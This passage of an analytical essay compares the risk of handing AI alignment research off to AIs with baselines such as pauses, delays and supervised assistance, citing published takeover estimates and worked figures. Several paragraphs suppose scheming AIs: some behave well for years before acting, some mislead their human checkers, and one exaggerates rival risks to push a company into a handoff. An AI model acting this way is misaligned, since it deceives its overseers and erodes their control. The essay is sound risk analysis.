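Permanent refusal avoids a handoff, but the yearly risk keeps adding up. At 1% a year, the total passes 30% after about 36 years. One commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* argued that people can't be trusted with weapons of mass destruction in the long term, and that even without superintelligence, another few hundred years of civilisation would probably lead to an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster with a superweapon. That prediction would hold if the yearly risk stayed at 1%, since the chance of catastrophe over 300 years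 would be about 95%.

That argument for a handoff is weaker than it sounds, because a danger counts in favour of handing off only if the AIs would reduce it. If the risk of nuclear war stayed the same after a handoff, it would add to the total risk with or without one. People also have several centuries to reduce these dangers by other means, such as better vaccines and arms control. The commenter's point applies to refusing a handoff for ever, and has little bearing on a delay of ten years.

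A comparison can also cover too short a period. The pause carries a risk of only 1% over its first year, because the hard decision comes later. A handoff could also look safe over a short period, since a scheming AI might behave well for years before it acted. A fair comparison has to extend past the end of any pause, and past the point where a scheming AI would no longer have a reason to wait.

### What the published estimates assume

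Readers easily miss the baseline behind a published estimate. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years unless somebody slows the AI companies down substantially. That forecast assumes the race continues, so it shouldn't be quoted as his estimate for a world that had slowed down.

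Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This seems to be his overall estimate, which allows for developers slowing down. If they took no precautions that slowed them significantly, he thought the risk would be significantly more than 10%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

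Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) gives a higher figure, a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He doesn't specify a period, but it is presumably much longer than a year, since Christiano thinks superintelligence is unlikely to arrive that soon.

MIRI's *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also argues that a strong enough policy response could prevent extinction.

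Bensinger and colleagues also quote two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. One is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years. The other, from April 2024, puts the "existential threat" at more than 50%, with no time frame. Hinton may have been answering two different questions.

Greenblatt and Stastny put the chance of success above 90%, assuming a good start. This is compatible with the alignment roadmap's warning that a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome, because the warning also covers everything that might go wrong before and during the handoff. If the company has a 50% chance of a good start, 90% of good starts succeed, and every bad start ends in catastrophe, its chance of success is only 45%. It would need at least a 56% chance of a good start for success to be more likely than not.

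| Who made the judgment | Judgment | Period | Assumed course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and Stastny (Redwood Research) | Over 90% chance of success | Not stated | Handoff with a good start and about a month of lead time |
| The alignment roadmap | Takeover arguably the most likely outcome | Not stated | A responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months follows the plan |
| Christiano (Patel) | Nearer 10% than 1% chance of takeover | One year | Whatever he expects developers to do |
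| Christiano (Patel) | Significantly more than 10% | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers significantly |
| Kokotajlo (Patel) | People probably lose control | A couple of years | No substantial slowdown |
| Bensinger and colleagues | Extinction is the expected outcome | Not stated | Someone builds superintelligence with roughly current methods |

Subtracting one of these judgments from another does not give the added risk of a handoff, because they cover different things. The 90% figure leaves out the chance of a bad start, and Christiano's estimate of about 10% covers only one year. A reader who took the 90% figure to mean that a handoff carries a 10% risk, then subtracted Christiano's estimate, would get an added risk of about zero, but the two figures don't support that conclusion.

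Christiano's estimate can't serve as a no-handoff baseline either. Patel, describing the interview, says the hope for alignment is that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. A developer relying on that hope would be handing off alignment research, or close to it. Subtracting Christiano's figure would therefore compare one handoff with a future that might contain another, probably a hastier one.

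People also count different outcomes as catastrophes. Christiano was talking about an AI takeover. The AI Futures Project says its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that a race would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". A small group could seize power with perfectly obedient AIs, so someone who counts that as a catastrophe will assign a higher risk to a race, and may do the same for a handoff in which one company's leaders control the AIs. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, which collects such estimates, warns that they are not strictly comparable because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions.

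It would be more useful to have one person's estimates for two courses of action, with the same definition and period for both. Kokotajlo's estimates for a race and for Plan A, which he gave to 80,000 Hours, come closest. But the difference between them measures the effect of a slowdown, and AIs end up with great power in both futures.

Such pairs are rare partly because few people have described the alternatives in enough detail for anyone to estimate their risks. Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, that nobody has publicly worked out the rival proposals as scenarios in nearly as much depth. That makes it hard to judge the tradeoffs or notice hidden contradictions, and he would like to see a large set of competing scenarios. With these, people would at least be estimating the risk of the same thing, though the scenarios wouldn't settle the probabilities.

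### Easy mistakes in choosing a baseline

Many bad comparisons pair the risk of one option in a race with the risk of the other in a calm world. An opponent of handoff might point out that handing off now carries a 30% risk while a pause carries 10%, even though the company would face a race if it refused. A supporter can make the reverse mistake by comparing a 10% risk from a well-prepared handoff with plenty of lead time to a 60% risk from human-paced research in a race. Handoff then seems to remove 50 percentage points of risk, but in the race the company is actually in, it would lower the risk from 60% to 30%, a reduction of 30 points.

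It is also easy to count the risk of misalignment for handoff but not for supervised assistance, even though supervised AIs can still scheme and mislead the people who check their work. Suppose the 45% risk of supervised assistance combines a 25% risk from misalignment with an outside risk of about 27%. Someone who assumed that human checking made the AIs safe would count only the outside risk and conclude that a handoff at 30% was slightly more dangerous, when it is actually 15 points safer.

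Supporters of a handoff leave out misalignment in a different place. A company may describe in detail how a rival's AIs could turn on everyone, then discuss only the good its own AIs could do, even though both companies might be using similar training methods and have similar evidence that their AIs are safe.

Another mistake is to assume a baseline that the decision-maker can't bring about. A safety team deciding whether to recommend a handoff may be right that an international pause would be far better, but it can't bring one about by recommending against the handoff. The opposite mistake is to treat something as fixed when the decision-maker could change it. A government makes this mistake if it treats the race between its own companies as inevitable, since it could regulate all of them.

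Plans often start from favourable assumptions. *Introducing Plan A*, for example, assumes that the United States makes only good choices while everybody else behaves naturally. That is a reasonable way to show an American president what is possible, but a company would need to allow for a president who made some bad choices or never adopted the plan.

### Whose decision is it?

The right baseline depends on who is choosing, because some actors have better alternatives than others.

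A single company can change its own research, security and timing, but it has limited influence over its rivals. Amodei assumes that others would carry on when he worries that stopping would leave AI to authoritarian powers. Greenblatt and Stastny say that a company might hand off even if the handoff is unlikely to go well, because it thinks the next developer is very likely to do worse. Realistic baselines for such a company include supervised assistance in a race and a six-month delay, but not a ten-year pause.

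The company's leaders may also care about something other than the risk. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk. Such leaders might oppose international coordination because it would leave them with less power, yet still tell the public that their only alternative was to let a reckless rival win. Measuring added risk treats the choice as the company's, even though a catastrophe would affect everyone.

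Two or three companies together may have much better alternatives than any of them has alone. Constantin reports that Christiano thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. He didn't say how many did, and he admitted that his own view wasn't widely held. Employees have some influence too, though those who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) think every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

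A government can slow all its companies at once and negotiate with other governments, so its baseline should include an attempt at a pause. In the example, an American president with a 60% chance of success should try, because the attempt carries a 26% risk, compared with 30% for letting a company hand off. With a 30% chance of success, the attempt would carry a 38% risk, so the president should let the company go ahead.

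A handoff might even help governments keep an agreement. *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests that the United States and China could use AIs to enforce a promise to respect each other's sovereignty, since neither can rely on the other's leaders to keep their word. But the AIs would have to be trustworthy, and if the two governments were confident of that, they would already have solved much of the problem that makes a handoff dangerous.

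Humanity as a whole has the best alternatives, because everyone could agree to stop, but nobody makes decisions for humanity. Comparing a handoff with what people could achieve together is still useful for judging the situation they have got themselves into and for deciding what to campaign for.

| Who is choosing | Realistic baseline in the example | Risk under the baseline | Added risk of handing off now |
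|---|---|---|---|
| A company in a race | Supervised assistance | 45% | −15 points |
| The same company with good security | Six-month delay, 10% outside risk | 26.2% | +3.8 points |
| A government with a 60% chance of agreeing a pause | An attempt at a pause | 26% | +4 points |
| Humanity, if everyone cooperated | A ten-year pause that holds | 10% | +20 points |

These results are consistent with one another. A company that can't safely delay may reduce the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points by handing off, even if the remaining risk is 20 points higher than humanity needed to run. The company would have made the best choice open to it, though governments would have done better not to leave it in that position.

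### Can "the alternatives are worse" excuse anything?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept that people might hand over trust because every other option is even worse, for example when an arms race towards superintelligence is about to turn into World War III. The objection is that almost anyone can make this argument, because a company can always claim that a rival is more reckless, and the rival can claim the same about the company.

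Suppose two companies each believe their own handoff would carry a 30% risk and the other's a 60% risk. Each concludes that it has to hand off first, but their estimates can't both be right. If both handoffs would in fact carry a 45% risk, neither company makes the world safer by going first, and rushing to do so could make both handoffs more dangerous.

People who call the alternatives hopeless can also make them less likely to work. If every leading company tells the government that a pause is impossible, officials will be less likely to try for one, and less likely to succeed if they do. In the example, reducing the chance of success from 60% to 40% raises the risk from attempting a pause from 26% to 34%, which makes a handoff the better choice. This is a good reason to take seriously Kokotajlo's plea to Greenblatt not to normalise trusting untrustworthy AIs.

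The AIs themselves may also influence the comparison, because a company might ask them how close its rivals are or how likely a delay is to end in disaster. A scheming AI that wanted people to hand off would have a reason to exaggerate both. If it persuaded the company that the outside risk of a six-month delay was 20% instead of 10%, the company would hand off immediately. Greenblatt and Stastny similarly say that if AIs argued that a handoff would be safe, people would have to discount the argument because the AIs might be working against them.

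The reply to the objection is that refusing a handoff is also a choice with its own risk. If refusal led to a 60% chance of catastrophe and a handoff to 30%, a company that refused on principle would double the danger to everyone. Declining to compare the two risks doesn't remove the risk of refusing, but people can insist that anyone who relies on the comparison make a claim specific enough to be proved wrong.

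A company deciding whether to hand off alignment research to AI could publish the alternatives it considered, including the safest one it could bring about, and its estimate of the risk of each. It could also say what would change its mind. Then if it refused a six-month delay because it put the outside risk at 20%, and an auditor found good evidence that the risk was only 12%, everyone would know that the company should wait. Outsiders can investigate some of the facts behind such an estimate, including how good the company's security is and how far behind its rivals are.

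The company should also have to show what it has done to improve its alternatives. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that the indifference point depends on a company's chances of persuading others to act. If a handoff isn't yet better than the alternatives, they think it would be good for the company to be able to make a clear case about the risks. A company that had warned the government, supported limits on its own research and still faced a reckless rival could reasonably say that it had run out of options. That justification would be weaker from a company that had lobbied against every limit, because it would have helped to create the race.

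Even a sound comparison shows only which course is less dangerous. In the example, the company that hands off in a race still leaves everyone with a 30% chance of catastrophe. The company might have no better choice, but a government that learned of this figure would have a strong reason to look for one.
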